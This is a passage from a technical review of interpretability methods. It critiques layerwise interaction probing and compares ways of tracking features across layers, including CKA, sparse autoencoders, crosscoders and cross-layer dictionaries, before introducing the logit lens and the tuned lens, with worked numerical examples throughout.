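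| MLP-7 and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 | Appear gradually from the middle layers on | Few at any depth |
| MLP-7 on tabular data | Appear quickly | Few at any depth |

For MLP-7 and VGG-11 on MNIST, the appendix mentions only that target interactions appear quickly, because the digits are easy to classify. So four of the ten combinations of network and data clearly show late removal of redundant interactions, and four have little redundancy to remove, which is a weaker result than "most networks".

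All four combinations with late removal use networks with skip connections, and all four with little redundancy use networks without them, a pattern worth testing. Cheng and colleagues attribute the slow start of MLP-7 and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 to the difficulty of the task, but ResNet-20's early layers already had target interactions on the same task.

Skip connections could plausibly explain this. In a residual network, unneeded interactions could accumulate until a later layer erases them, whereas each layer of a plain stack can leave them out. But the evidence for this is limited. ResNet-20 is the only residual image network in the layer-by-layer comparison, and it differs from VGG-11 in more than its skip connections. BERT and DistilBERT were also trained on large amounts of general text before fine-tuning, which could by itself explain why their middle layers contain interactions that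 the sentiment task does not need.

### How much of the late fall the definitions guarantee

At the final layer, completeness is 100% and redundancy is zero by definition, because the final layer is compared with itself. Any redundancy in earlier layers must therefore disappear by that point.

Even random replacement of interactions would produce curves suggesting that a network steadily collects target interactions and discards redundant ones. If every layer replaced a random 20% of its interaction strength with interactions on new sets, keeping the total strength constant, about 33% (0.8^5) of the strength present five layers before the end would survive to the final layer. Completeness at that layer would be 33% and redundancy 67%. One layer before the end, completeness would be 80% and redundancy 20%.

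The choice of reference layer also determines which interactions count as redundant. If the two layers in the worked example were swapped, the overlap would still be 1.5, but the forgotten and new strengths would exchange values. Set D would become a redundant interaction, and set B would become a target.

Some of the findings do not follow from the definitions. In the random-swap network, redundancy only falls, so the early rise that Cheng and colleagues report for most interactions needs another explanation. A change in total strength is also informative. The definitions imply that

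layer's total strength / final layer's total strength = completeness / (1 − redundancy)

For example, a layer with 90% completeness and 40% redundancy has 1.5 times the final layer's strength. The definitions don't require a layer to have more strength than the final layer.

This makes the ResNet-20 result the most convincing of the set. Its later layers dropped high-order interactions without adding new ones, so they must have reduced the total strength, which random swapping would not do. Scaling could still have distorted the result, and checking the unscaled effects or the number of salient interactions would help rule that out.

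### New to the layer or newly readable

A linear probe determines what counts as an interaction in a layer, so an interaction can count as new because it has just become linearly readable. In the XOR network, an extreme case, the hidden layer adds all the interactions, although the input already determines the answer.

Cheng and colleagues describe their measure as capturing what a classifier can use directly, and say that early layers contain many simple local patterns that a linear classifier cannot yet use for the task. But they also describe newly readable interactions as new knowledge. In terms of usable information, a layer that adds such interactions has made existing information usable by a linear classifier.

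"Forgotten" is similarly ambiguous. A probe on a later layer may give no weight to an interaction because better evidence has become available, even though the representation still contains it. In BERT, the residual stream could carry such an interaction to the last layer without the output depending on it, and the metrics would still record it as forgotten.

For image classifiers, the score itself can also create interactions. With two possible labels, as in SST-2, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. If every unit responded to one word only, the score would contain no interactions between words. With ten labels, the formula is

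log-odds of the true label = z_true − log(sum of e^z over the other labels)

where z is the classifier's weighted sum for a label. The logarithm of a sum is not linear, so the score can combine parts that the layer keeps separate.

For example, a picture of a cat might have three possible labels, "cat", "dog" and "fox", with z equal to zero for each when everything in the picture is hidden. The ears lower z for "dog" by 5, and the tail lowers z for "fox" by 5.

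| Visible parts | z for cat, dog, fox | Log-odds of cat | Effect of this set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Ears | 0, −5, 0 | −0.01 | 0.69 |
| Tail | 0, 0, −5 | −0.01 | 0.69 |
| Ears and tail | 0, −5, −5 | 4.31 | 3.63 |

The ears and the tail together rule out both rivals, while either part alone rules out only one, and the pair receives an effect about five times as large as either part's. Yet each z is a sum of contributions from separate parts, so no unit needs to respond to the ears and the tail jointly. Even a linear classifier on raw pixels could have such interactions.

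The network's final score uses the same formula, so these interactions appear on both sides of the comparison and do not obviously favour one layer. But they make it harder to treat an interaction in an early image layer as something the layer computed. Analysing only the true label's z, which is linear in the representation, would be a simple remedy. The results for BERT and DistilBERT do not have this problem.

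### The replies to objections about probing

Cheng and colleagues answer four objections that Belinkov collected in a 2022 review of probing. They defend their choice of a linear classifier by saying they want to know what information can be used directly from a layer, rather than the most any classifier could extract. This is reasonable, as long as the conclusions are about linear readability.

Another objection is that a probe's performance means little without a baseline. The researchers reply that they are not comparing overall performance, and that they found similar interactions in neighbouring layers, which they regard as partial evidence that the method is faithful. A method that mostly picked up noise would be unlikely to produce this similarity. It is still a weak test, because neighbouring layers usually have related representations, so two probes trained for the same task could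 agree whether or not the network used the information they extracted. Repeating the measurement on a network with random weights, as Alain and Bengio did for accuracy, would show how many of the target interactions appear without training.

The most serious objection is that the network may not use what the probe finds. Cheng and colleagues call this issue central to their research and point to their finding that middle layers contain redundant interactions, which later layers forget. But the same result would appear if the objection were correct. If a probe picks up an interaction that the network never uses, the interaction will be missing from the network's output, and the metrics will classify it as redundant. A high redundancy score could therefore mean that the network formed an interaction and then removed it, or that only the probe ever used it.

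An intervention could separate the two cases, but the study didn't include one. Researchers could remove the directions in a middle layer that carry a redundant interaction, then check whether the later layers behave differently. If nothing changed, the interaction would probably come from the probe.

The last objection is that a probe's training data limit what the probe can find. The researchers concede this drawback and reduce it by training the probes on the same data as the network.

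Probes on different layers may also fit the data to different degrees. MLP-7 has 1,024 units in every layer, so its probes are all the same size, but a convolutional network's early layers are usually much larger than its late ones. The first layer of a standard VGG-11 outputs 65,536 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image, and a linear probe on all of them would have more than enough parameters to fit the 50,000 training images. The probe's interactions might then reflect chance patterns in the training set.

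### Small samples and old networks

Thirty images is a small sample, particularly for measuring complex interactions. Completeness is a ratio, so when the final layer has only a few salient interactions of some high order, gaining or losing one can change the ratio a lot. Noise also affects complex interactions the most. Cheng and colleagues report that high-order interactions do not become nearly complete even in later layers, and that networks learn extremely high-order ones late and unstably, though part of that instability may come from the measurement. Their curves leave out the four highest orders, where the networks had almost no interactions.

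The cutoff for salience also adds variation. When layers are compared, the cutoff is 5% of the largest effect for the same input and layer. One very strong interaction can therefore raise the cutoff above many moderate ones, which will count as salient again at the next layer if the strong one weakens.

Fitting each layer separately could have a similar effect. An OR interaction between two parts is equivalent to three AND effects, so the same scores can be described in more than one way. If the optimiser found different descriptions at two layers with nearly identical scores, the metrics would show interactions disappearing and appearing. In ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the interactions hardly changed when the noise allowance varied between 3% and 5%. This suggests the fit is fairly stable in that setting, but does not test whether it is equally stable from layer to layer or in other networks.

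BERT is a small model from 2018, and DistilBERT is even smaller. The 50 sentences had exactly ten words each, and Cheng and colleagues avoided words without a clear meaning, such as stop words. These restrictions make the calculation possible, but the results provide little evidence about long texts, where small words like "not" and "but" can change the meaning of a whole passage.

### Extensions to large language models

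No one seems to have replicated the layer-by-layer results independently or repeated the measurement on a large language model. One obstacle is the amount of computation long prompts require, which *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) avoids by calculating interactions among selected words only. Another is that a probe trained on the model's own task, predicting the next token, would need one label for every token in the vocabulary.

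A later paper from the same group in Shanghai, *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026), instead calculates interactions from the final outputs of large models. It covers language models with up to 14 billion parameters, image classifiers and a network for three-dimensional shapes. The models averaged between 10.2 and 79.1 salient interactions per input, and this number did not change much with model size. The 100 largest interaction effects alone accounted for about 99.7% of the variation in the scores across masked inputs. These results extend the evidence for sparsity to models from 2024 and 2025, but they do not show at which layer the interactions form.

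They also state that the whole network, rather than particular neurons, encodes an interaction, and that interactions are only one possible description of what a network computes. Both caveats apply to the layerwise results. An interaction "in layer 5" is a property of the first five layers and a probe together. Finding one does not show which units in layer 5 are responsible, or whether layer 5 computed the interaction or passed it on from earlier layers.

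The closest relative of the layerwise bookkeeping tracks changes over training instead of depth. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the subject is supervised fine-tuning, in which a trained language model learns from examples of a narrower task. They fine-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and sorted the interactions after t training steps into three groups:

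- removed: salient before fine-tuning but not at step t
- preserved: salient before fine-tuning and at every step up to t
- newly emerged: salient at step t but not preserved

Fine-tuning mainly removed complex interactions whose positive and negative effects roughly cancelled. Most of this removal happened early, for example within the first 1,000 steps, and further training mainly introduced similar interactions again. The scores come from the model's own output, so these results avoid the doubts about probes. But they are biased, because the preserved group can only shrink. An interaction that falls below the cutoff once and then returns counts as newly emerged from then on.

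In an earlier study from the group, *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) examined training examples for which a network develops complex, mutually cancelling interactions when it overfits. Networks with similar accuracy usually had entirely different sets of such examples. The weights in the early layers largely determined which examples these were, while the weights in later layers and the network's design mattered much less. The study again measured interactions from the final output, so it does not show at what depth they become readable. It does suggest that a complex interaction can originate well before the layer where a probe first detects it.

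### When the layers themselves are the parts

Kim and Lim (*Functional Depth Is Learned*, 2026) apply the formula behind AND interactions to the layers of language models. They remove layers instead of masking words, and measure what a group of layers jointly adds to the residual stream beyond the contributions of its smaller subgroups. When a layer is removed, the stream passes by it unchanged. This is a natural definition of absence, so they don't have to search for a neutral baseline value.

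For two layers, the joint part is the change that the earlier layer causes in what the later one writes. Suppose the stream holds the number 1, the first layer adds 2, and the second adds a copy of whatever it receives.

| Layers present | Stream at the end |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| First only | 3 |
| Second only | 2 |
| Both | 6 |

The joint part is 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, because the second layer writes 3 when the first is present and would have written 1 without it. Kim and Lim divide the joint part by what the last layer in the group actually writes, which gives 2/3 here. This ratio can exceed 1 when effects cancel, so it is not a share.

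They measured this ratio for groups of two to six neighbouring layers in seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families, with 410 million to 7 billion parameters. The ratio rose during training for every group size in every model. In Pythia-6.9B, it rose from 0.30 before training to 0.54 at the last checkpoint they used for pairs, and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. In every case, subtracting the joint part from the stream also harmed the model's predictions more than subtracting a random vector of the same length. The joint part therefore matters to the output, which Cheng and colleagues did not show for their redundant interactions.

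An interaction between layers does not identify any words that the model combines, so this result is not a replication. A large joint part can also arise from simple operations, such as the copying in the example. But the result complicates the idea that each layer adds some interactions and drops others. If what a layer writes depends heavily on its neighbours, an interaction that first becomes readable at layer 12 may be produced jointly by layers 8 to 12, and crediting it to layer 12 alone would be misleading.

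## Matching learned features from one layer to the next

An interaction in a layer's score identifies a combination of input parts, but not which numbers in the layer encode it. Features are easier to locate, because each one is a direction in the representation, but it is hard to tell whether a feature in one layer is the same as a feature in a later one. Researchers have tested this in several ways, and their estimates of how many features have a counterpart in a later layer range from about 2% to nearly all.

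### One score for two layers

The simplest approach ignores individual features and compares two layers as wholes. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), counts two layers as similar if the same pairs of inputs lie close together in both. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the calculation in this form:

1. Run n inputs through the network. Put one layer's representations in the rows of a matrix X and the other layer's in the rows of Y.
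2. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each entry of K is the dot product of two inputs' representations.
3. Subtract the average representation by computing K̄ = HKH and L̄ = HLH, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ.
4. CKA = ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ / (‖K̄‖ · ‖L̄‖).

Here ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K̄‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that the result is the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices. It ranges from 0 to 1. Both matrices are n × n, so the layers can have different numbers of units.

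Rotating a representation or scaling all of it equally leaves CKA unchanged, but other invertible linear maps can change it, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) points out. Two random bits are enough to show what this means for tracking concepts:

| First layer | Second layer | CKA | What a linear classifier can no longer read |
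|---|---|---|---|
| (x1, x2) | (x1 XOR x2, x2) | 0.50 | x1 |
| (x1, x2) | (x1, x1 XOR x2) | 0.50 | x2 |
| (10·x1, x2) | (10·x1, x1 XOR x2) | 0.9999 | x2 |
| (x1, x2) | (10·x1, x2) | 0.71 | Nothing |

The first two rows have the same score, although different concepts disappear. In the third row, a concept disappears but the score barely changes, because x1 varies so much more than x2 that it dominates every dot product. In the last row, the score falls by more than a quarter, but a linear classifier can still extract exactly the same information. So we can't tell from a CKA of 0.95 between two layers which concepts changed, or whether any did.

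### What one layer can rebuild of another

Liang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Consistency between Neural Networks and Beyond*, split a representation into parts instead of giving it a single score. They train a model to rebuild one representation, y, from another:

y = y⁽⁰⁾ + y⁽¹⁾ + … + y⁽ᴷ⁾ + remainder

The part y⁽⁰⁾ needs only a linear map, y⁽¹⁾ needs one nonlinear step, and so on. The remainder is what the model cannot rebuild. Liang and colleagues, including Quanshi Zhang of the Shanghai group, used this split mainly to compare separately trained networks, for example to study why knowledge distillation works. It also applies to two layers of one network.

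When a layer changes (x1, x2) to (x1 XOR x2, x2), the second number needs only a linear map, but the XOR needs a nonlinear step. The method can therefore separate what the layer copied from what it computed. CKA, which gave 0.5 for the two representations, could not make this distinction.

In a plain stack, a flexible enough model can always reconstruct a later layer from an earlier one, since the network itself does so. Lost information therefore shows up only when the model reconstructs an earlier layer from a later one. In the plain XOR network, for example, the best reconstruction of x1 from the hidden layer is h1/2. This is exact when the two input bits are equal, but when they differ it gives 0.5, which is off by 0.5 whether x1 is 0 or 1.

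The parts are still whole vectors, and somebody has to work out what each one represents. A dictionary of features makes that easier.

### Sparse autoencoders

Individual units in a layer are often poor candidates for features because many respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has units by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. This works as long as only a few features are active at once.

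A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which adds the features back together:

- f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)
- x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

Here x is the layer's representation and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The list f has many more entries than x, and nearly all of them should be zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on active features. Instead of the penalty, some versions keep the K largest activations and set the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's decoder direction, the vector the feature contributes when active. Researchers usually label a feature by asking a language model to describe the texts that activate it.

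Each layer's dictionary is trained separately, so feature 812 at layer 5 and feature 812 at layer 6 are unrelated. Researchers therefore have to match features between the dictionaries after training.

### Matching by direction

In a transformer, a feature that no layer alters keeps its direction in the residual stream, so its decoder direction is a natural way to identify it.

*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) matches features across the layers of Gemma 2 2B, using published dictionaries of about 16,000 features each. Its method, which needs no text, pairs every feature with exactly one feature at the next layer, choosing the pairs that minimise the total squared difference between the dictionaries' weights.

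Representations get larger with depth, which would distort the comparison. In these dictionaries, a feature is active only above a threshold θ, and θ grows along with the representations. Balagansky and colleagues therefore multiply each feature's decoder direction by its θ before matching. The product is the smallest contribution the feature makes when active, so the method compares features at the size they have in the model.

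A language model checked each pair by comparing the two features' written descriptions and judging whether they meant the same thing. Almost none of the pairs in the first layers had the same meaning. From layer 10 onwards the pairs were much better, and a feature's meaning remained similar for about five layers.

The poor results in early layers seem to come partly from the dictionaries' uneven sparsity. The average number of active features per token ranged from 59 to 141 in the first six layers, but only from 69 to 83 between layers 6 and 24. When Balagansky and colleagues switched to dictionaries with more even sparsity, the matched features predicted the next layer's representations considerably better.

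They also tested the matches by skipping a layer. They encoded the stream before the layer, swapped each feature for its partner, and decoded with the next layer's dictionary. After layer 10, this did little harm to the model's predictions. But encoding and decoding the earlier stream with its own dictionary, without any matching, worked at least as well. One layer changes the stream so little that the result is only weak evidence for the matches.

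One-to-one matching also gives every feature a partner, however bad, so it cannot by itself identify a feature as new or gone. Laptev and colleagues drop this restriction in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025). They look for a feature's nearest neighbours, by cosine similarity, both in the earlier stream and in what the layer's attention and feedforward parts write. The positions of the close neighbours suggest a label:

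| Close match in the earlier stream? | Close match in what the layer writes? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Inherited |
| Yes | Yes | Transformed |
| No | Yes | New |
| No | No | Unexplained |

If a feature in the earlier stream has no close match in the later one, it counts as gone. Linking these labels across many layers gives a graph of where features first appear, how many layers they persist through, and where they disappear.

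These labels depend on the cutoff for a close match, and they can be wrong when a feature rotates. Suppose a feature's direction turns by 20 degrees in the same plane at every layer. Its cosine similarity with itself one layer earlier is 0.94, so every step looks like inheritance. Between layers three apart, the similarity is only 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.7, comparing those layers directly would label the feature as dead, even if it responded to the same inputs throughout.

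### Matching by joint activation

The alternative is to match features that are active on the same inputs, regardless of their directions. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) applied both criteria to the same dictionaries and got almost opposite results.

The study covers two transformers trained on gene activity in single cells, Geneformer and scGPT. For each of Geneformer's 18 layers, Kendiukhov trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,608 features, 32 of them active at a time, to rebuild vectors of 1,152 numbers. Two features counted as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. By this test only 2% to 3% of features had a match in the adjacent layer. The decline for features of the first layer, layer 0, was:

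| Compared with | Layer-0 features with a match |
|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 114 (2.5%) |
| Layer 2 | 93 (2.0%) |
| Layer 4 | 67 (1.5%) |
| Layer 6 | 25 (0.5%) |
| Layer 8 | 10 (0.2%) |
| Layer 10 | 1 |

The table doesn't look like steady turnover, although Kendiukhov concludes that the model rebuilds its biological content at every layer. A small group of features seems to keep its direction for several layers, while the rest have no match even one layer on. If each layer replaced a random 97.5% of the features, only about three of the original 4,608 would still have a match at layer 2, but 93 did. Only 3.7% of the features that lasted four to ten layers corresponded to a known biological category, compared with 59.6% of the shorter-lived ones.

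To match features by joint activation, Kendiukhov linked two features if they were active at the same position more than eight times as often as expected by chance. Between 97.4% and 99.8% of Geneformer's features had at least one such link to a feature five or six layers later.

This second figure probably overstates persistence. A feature needs only one partner among thousands, and rare features can get one by chance. Two features that are each active at 100 of 500,000 positions would coincide 0.02 times on average by chance, so a single coincidence is already 50 times the expected rate. Partners also don't have to represent the same thing. One of the strongest links joins a feature for the regulation of mTORC1, a protein complex that controls cell growth, to a later feature for autophagy, in which a cell recycles its own parts. These processes are related but different, so a layer that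 went from one to the other would have computed something new instead of preserving the earlier feature.

### One dictionary for many layers

Crosscoders build the criterion of joint activation into the dictionary. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced them as a variant of sparse autoencoders that reads all the layers at once and rebuilds all of them from a single list of features:

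- f = ReLU(Σ over layers l of W_encˡ·aˡ + b_enc)
- âˡ = W_decˡ·f + b_decˡ

Here aˡ is the representation at layer l and âˡ is its reconstruction. Each feature has one activation per token but a separate decoder direction for every layer. The loss is

Σ over l of ‖aˡ − âˡ‖² + Σ over l and i of fᵢ·‖W_decˡ,ᵢ‖

where W_decˡ,ᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i at layer l. The second term charges a feature for the length of its decoder direction at every layer. A feature with length 1 at four layers costs as much as four equally active features with length 1 at one layer each, so sharing saves nothing on the penalty. What it saves is entries in the dictionary.

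Removing duplicate features can simplify a description a lot. Lindsey and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which two features persist over five layers and combine to form a third, which is present in three of those layers. Separate autoencoders for each layer would find 13 features in total, most of them duplicates, whereas an ideal crosscoder would find three.

A crosscoder trained on the residual stream of an 18-layer language model had a clearly lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of features, which suggests that the layers share a lot of structure. The crosscoder needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss as the autoencoders.

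Lindsey and colleagues used the length of each feature's decoder vector at every layer to see where the feature was present. Most features were strongest at one layer and weaker on either side. Some dropped off suddenly, but many faded gradually, and their decoder vectors were still substantially long at most or all layers. They presented these results as preliminary and noted that gradual growth could mean either that several layers build a feature jointly or that one layer produces it and the next amplifies it.

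The features' directions were more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but they drifted substantially, even where the feature stayed strong. One feature persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. Yun and colleagues' earlier method (2021) used one set of directions for all layers, so it would have split such a feature into several.

Lindsey and colleagues also found a possible cause of the rotation. They trained a crosscoder on the stream just before a feedforward network and on that network's output. The features fell into three clear groups, those present only in the input, only in the output, or in both. The network had newly computed the output-only features, which were often more abstract. For instance, one responded to words for uniqueness in general, and its main inputs were features for particular words such as "special". Shared features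 had only weakly similar directions in the input and output. Feedforward networks therefore seem to pass on many features with the same meaning but in a different direction, and comparing directions could lead researchers to count such a feature as one death and one birth.

Matching features by joint activation has the opposite weakness, because a crosscoder can merge two concepts that always occur together into one feature, even if the early layers represent one concept and the late layers represent the other.

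### Do crosscoder features really span layers?

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, question whether a long decoder direction at a layer shows that the feature depends on that layer. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight middle layers of four language models, GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. Then they set one layer's input to zero at a time and measured the relative change S in each feature's activation. Their measure, functional coherence, is

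(sum of S over all layers) / (largest S at any layer)

The score ranges from 1, when the activation depends on a single layer, to 8, when it depends equally on all eight. If removing one layer changes the activation by 80% and removing any one of the other seven changes it by 10%, the score is 1.5/0.8, or about 1.9.

In Pythia-410M, the same ratio calculated from decoder lengths averaged more than 7 for an ordinary crosscoder, but functional coherence averaged only about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that crosscoders largely fail to find features that span layers.

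I would put this more narrowly: the encoder takes most of its evidence from one or two layers.

A feature that stays unchanged in the residual stream for eight layers is equally readable from any of them, so a crosscoder can detect it at one layer and still correctly represent it as present in all eight. Lindsey and colleagues tried a version that reads each feature from a single layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. Its features would score 1 however long they lasted. Low functional coherence is therefore evidence about how a dictionary detects a feature, and only indirectly about how long the network keeps it.

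Demou and colleagues' alternative, the factorised masked crosscoder, builds the weights for all layers from a small set of shared components, so a feature's directions at different layers are no longer independent. During training, it also hides each layer from the encoder with 5% probability, but the dictionary must still rebuild every layer, including the hidden ones. The loss is the average squared error over the eight layers, with a limit on the number of active features instead of a penalty.

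With both changes, functional coherence in Pythia-410M roughly doubled. Sharing components without hiding layers did not raise it. Hiding layers directly rewards features that draw on several layers, so the increase is weak evidence about the network itself.

In Gemma 2 2B, features with high coherence responded to groups such as US states and cities or verbs of advocacy, while those with low coherence responded to digits or closing brackets. A language model judged 3,319 features of the new dictionary to be meaningful concepts, compared with 405 for the ordinary crosscoder. The squared error of reconstruction in Gemma also fell from 3.29 to 2.07, though separate autoencoders reached 1.58. But hiding layers lowered the features' average score on six classification tasks, from 81.9 to 73.0 in Gemma, so features that depend on more layers are not better in every respect.

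### Training one layer's features to predict the next

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, keep a separate dictionary for each layer but train the dictionaries to fit together. Training has two phases:

1. With 64 active features, each layer's dictionary learns to predict the next layer's representation, and the loss is the squared error. The last dictionary learns to reproduce the model's output probabilities.
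2. With only 32 active features, training starts again at the output and moves backwards one layer at a time. Each dictionary's prediction goes through the next layer's encoder, and the loss is ‖ẑ − z‖², where z is the next layer's actual list of feature activations and ẑ is the predicted one.

To measure how clearly features correspond, Kaneko and colleagues multiply the next layer's encoder by the current layer's decoder. Each entry of the product is the strength of the link between one feature and a possible successor. In GPT-2 Large, the five strongest links made up 54.5% of a feature's total link strength, compared with 37.4% for crosscoders and 23.1% for ordinary sparse autoencoders. The results were similar in the other seven models.

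They then followed individual features through GPT-2 Large. One feature for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. A feature for speech split into one for what somebody said and one for who said it. Other features merged, and one for local syntax gradually lost its successor. This gives more detail than counting the features that persist, since one-to-one matching would have to describe a split as one feature continuing and a new one appearing.

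Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of correspondence overlap with the training objective, and rely on interventions as the more independent evidence. Removing their most active features changed the models' output distributions more than removing those from the strongest comparison method (an average divergence of 0.216 against 0.185). Their features also steered sentiment and truthfulness best in 15 of 16 settings. These tests show that the features affect the output, but not that the network computes a particular feature's successor from that feature.

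In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) assign each word a single dictionary entry, the sparsest code possible. A decoder uses that entry and some context from the lower layer to predict a higher layer, for example layer 12 of RoBERTa from layer 8. The loss is the squared error plus a small penalty for the distance between the encoder's output and the chosen entry. To test the entries, they removed the direction of the most important word's entry and measured how far a probe's accuracy fell. On toxic comments in RoBERTa it fell by 33%, compared with 1% for a dictionary trained on one layer and 38% for simple clustering. On film reviews the cross-layer and single-layer dictionaries were almost equal, at 93.2% and 92.8%, so predicting a higher layer does not reliably produce more important concepts.

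### The network or the dictionary?

The persistence results disagree mostly because they measure different things:

| Study | Test of persistence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kendiukhov, Geneformer | Similar decoder direction | 2–3% match in the adjacent layer |
| Kendiukhov, Geneformer | At least one strong joint activation | 97.4–99.8% over five or six layers |
| Balagansky and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | Similar description after one-to-one matching | About five layers, from layer 10 on |
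| Lindsey and colleagues, 18-layer model | Decoder length in a shared dictionary | Many features span most or all layers |
| Demou and colleagues, Pythia-410M | Effect of removing a layer from the input | Dependence on about two of eight layers |

The models differ too, and a network trained on gene activity may behave differently from one trained on text. A simpler possible explanation for the low figure is that two dictionaries can differ even when they describe the same layer.

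Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders differing only in their random seed learn different features (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025). Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues measured how agreement depends on the amount of training data (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). They trained dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared each with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens from that layer. A feature had a strict match if comparing encoders and comparing decoders gave the same partner, both with a cosine similarity above 0.7. For one common type of autoencoder, 2.2% of features had a strict match after training on 5 million tokens, 16.9% after 25 million and 28.9% after 50 million.

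So two dictionaries for a single layer can agree on as few features as Kendiukhov found between adjacent layers. Kendiukhov trained each Geneformer dictionary on just 1 million positions, in five passes. The comparison is loose, because the models and dictionary sizes differ and Ghosh and colleagues' criterion is stricter. Still, it gives reason to doubt that the 2% to 3% measures what a layer of Geneformer changes. Such disagreement between dictionaries would also explain why the count fell sharply at the first step and slowly at the second, since most features would fail to match in any other dictionary, whether it was for a nearby layer or a distant one.

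Looser matching doesn't solve the problem. After 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder already gave the same partner for 66.6% of features, but these were often poor matches. In another type of autoencoder, Ghosh and colleagues found a feature for medical topics whose partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

According to Ghosh and colleagues, a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features which change with the random seed contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that recur across seeds. The dictionaries share these subspaces but use different axes within them, so features that differ between dictionaries are not necessarily noise.

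Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe one way this could happen. Some properties, such as the day of the week, vary around a circle rather than along a line. In their experiments with artificial data, autoencoders covered a circle with many features, each active on a short arc, but did not do this when the points also varied in their distance from the centre. If two dictionaries each used four evenly spaced features, with one set turned 45 degrees from the other, the best cosine similarity would be 0.71, barely above the usual cutoff, although both dictionaries would describe the same circle. Michaud and colleagues leave open how common this is in real networks.

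A matching study can test whether features fail to match because the network changed them or because dictionary training is inconsistent. It does this by training two dictionaries on the same layer with different seeds and using the share of features that match as a baseline. If 30% of features match within a layer and 29% match between adjacent layers, the layer has changed almost nothing that the method can detect. If 90% match within a layer and 3% match between layers, the mismatch comes from the network, although the layer may have rotated some features rather than replaced them.

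## How a language model's answer forms and what its later layers add

A language model's output step turns its last vector into a prediction. This step provides one fixed translation from vectors to words, whereas two feature dictionaries for the same layer can disagree. Applying it to an earlier layer shows which token the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. Researchers have combined these early readouts with experiments that remove layers, but they still disagree about how much the second half of a language model contributes.

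### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced this readout and named it the logit lens. It has four steps:

1. Take the residual stream h after some layer, at the token where the model has to predict what comes next.
2. Rescale h with the model's final normalisation step.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit.
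4. Turn the scores into probabilities with softmax.

At the last layer, these steps produce the model's actual prediction. At an earlier layer, they leave out whatever the later layers would add.

In the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the early readouts were either nonsense or crude guesses, often with the right part of speech. By the middle layers, the model's final prediction was usually among the leading candidates. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", an intermediate layer's top continuation was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with "oregressive". Some predictions became the top candidate only in the last few layers. This happened with the second "plasma" in a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", although the model could have copied it from the first.

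The lens is not guaranteed to work. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same answers, but applying the output step to earlier vectors would then give meaningless results. The post suggests two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Each layer adds to the stream, which tends to keep existing content in the same coordinates, and training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

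### The tuned lens

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens often fails on other models. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the token the model had just read rather than a plausible next token.

Suppose the stream holds two numbers, which the output step uses as the scores for "cat" and "the" (ignoring normalisation). After a middle layer, the stream is (2, 0), and the later layers add 3 to the second number, whatever the text. The final stream is (2, 3), so the model predicts "the", but the logit lens predicts "cat" at the middle layer. The lens would also be wrong if the later layers swapped the two numbers. In both cases, the stream at the middle layer already determines the answer, but not in the form the output step requires.

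The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned linear map at each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A·h + b)

In the example, b would be (0, 3) in the first case, and in the second case A would swap the two numbers. Training leaves the model fixed and adjusts A and b to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical.

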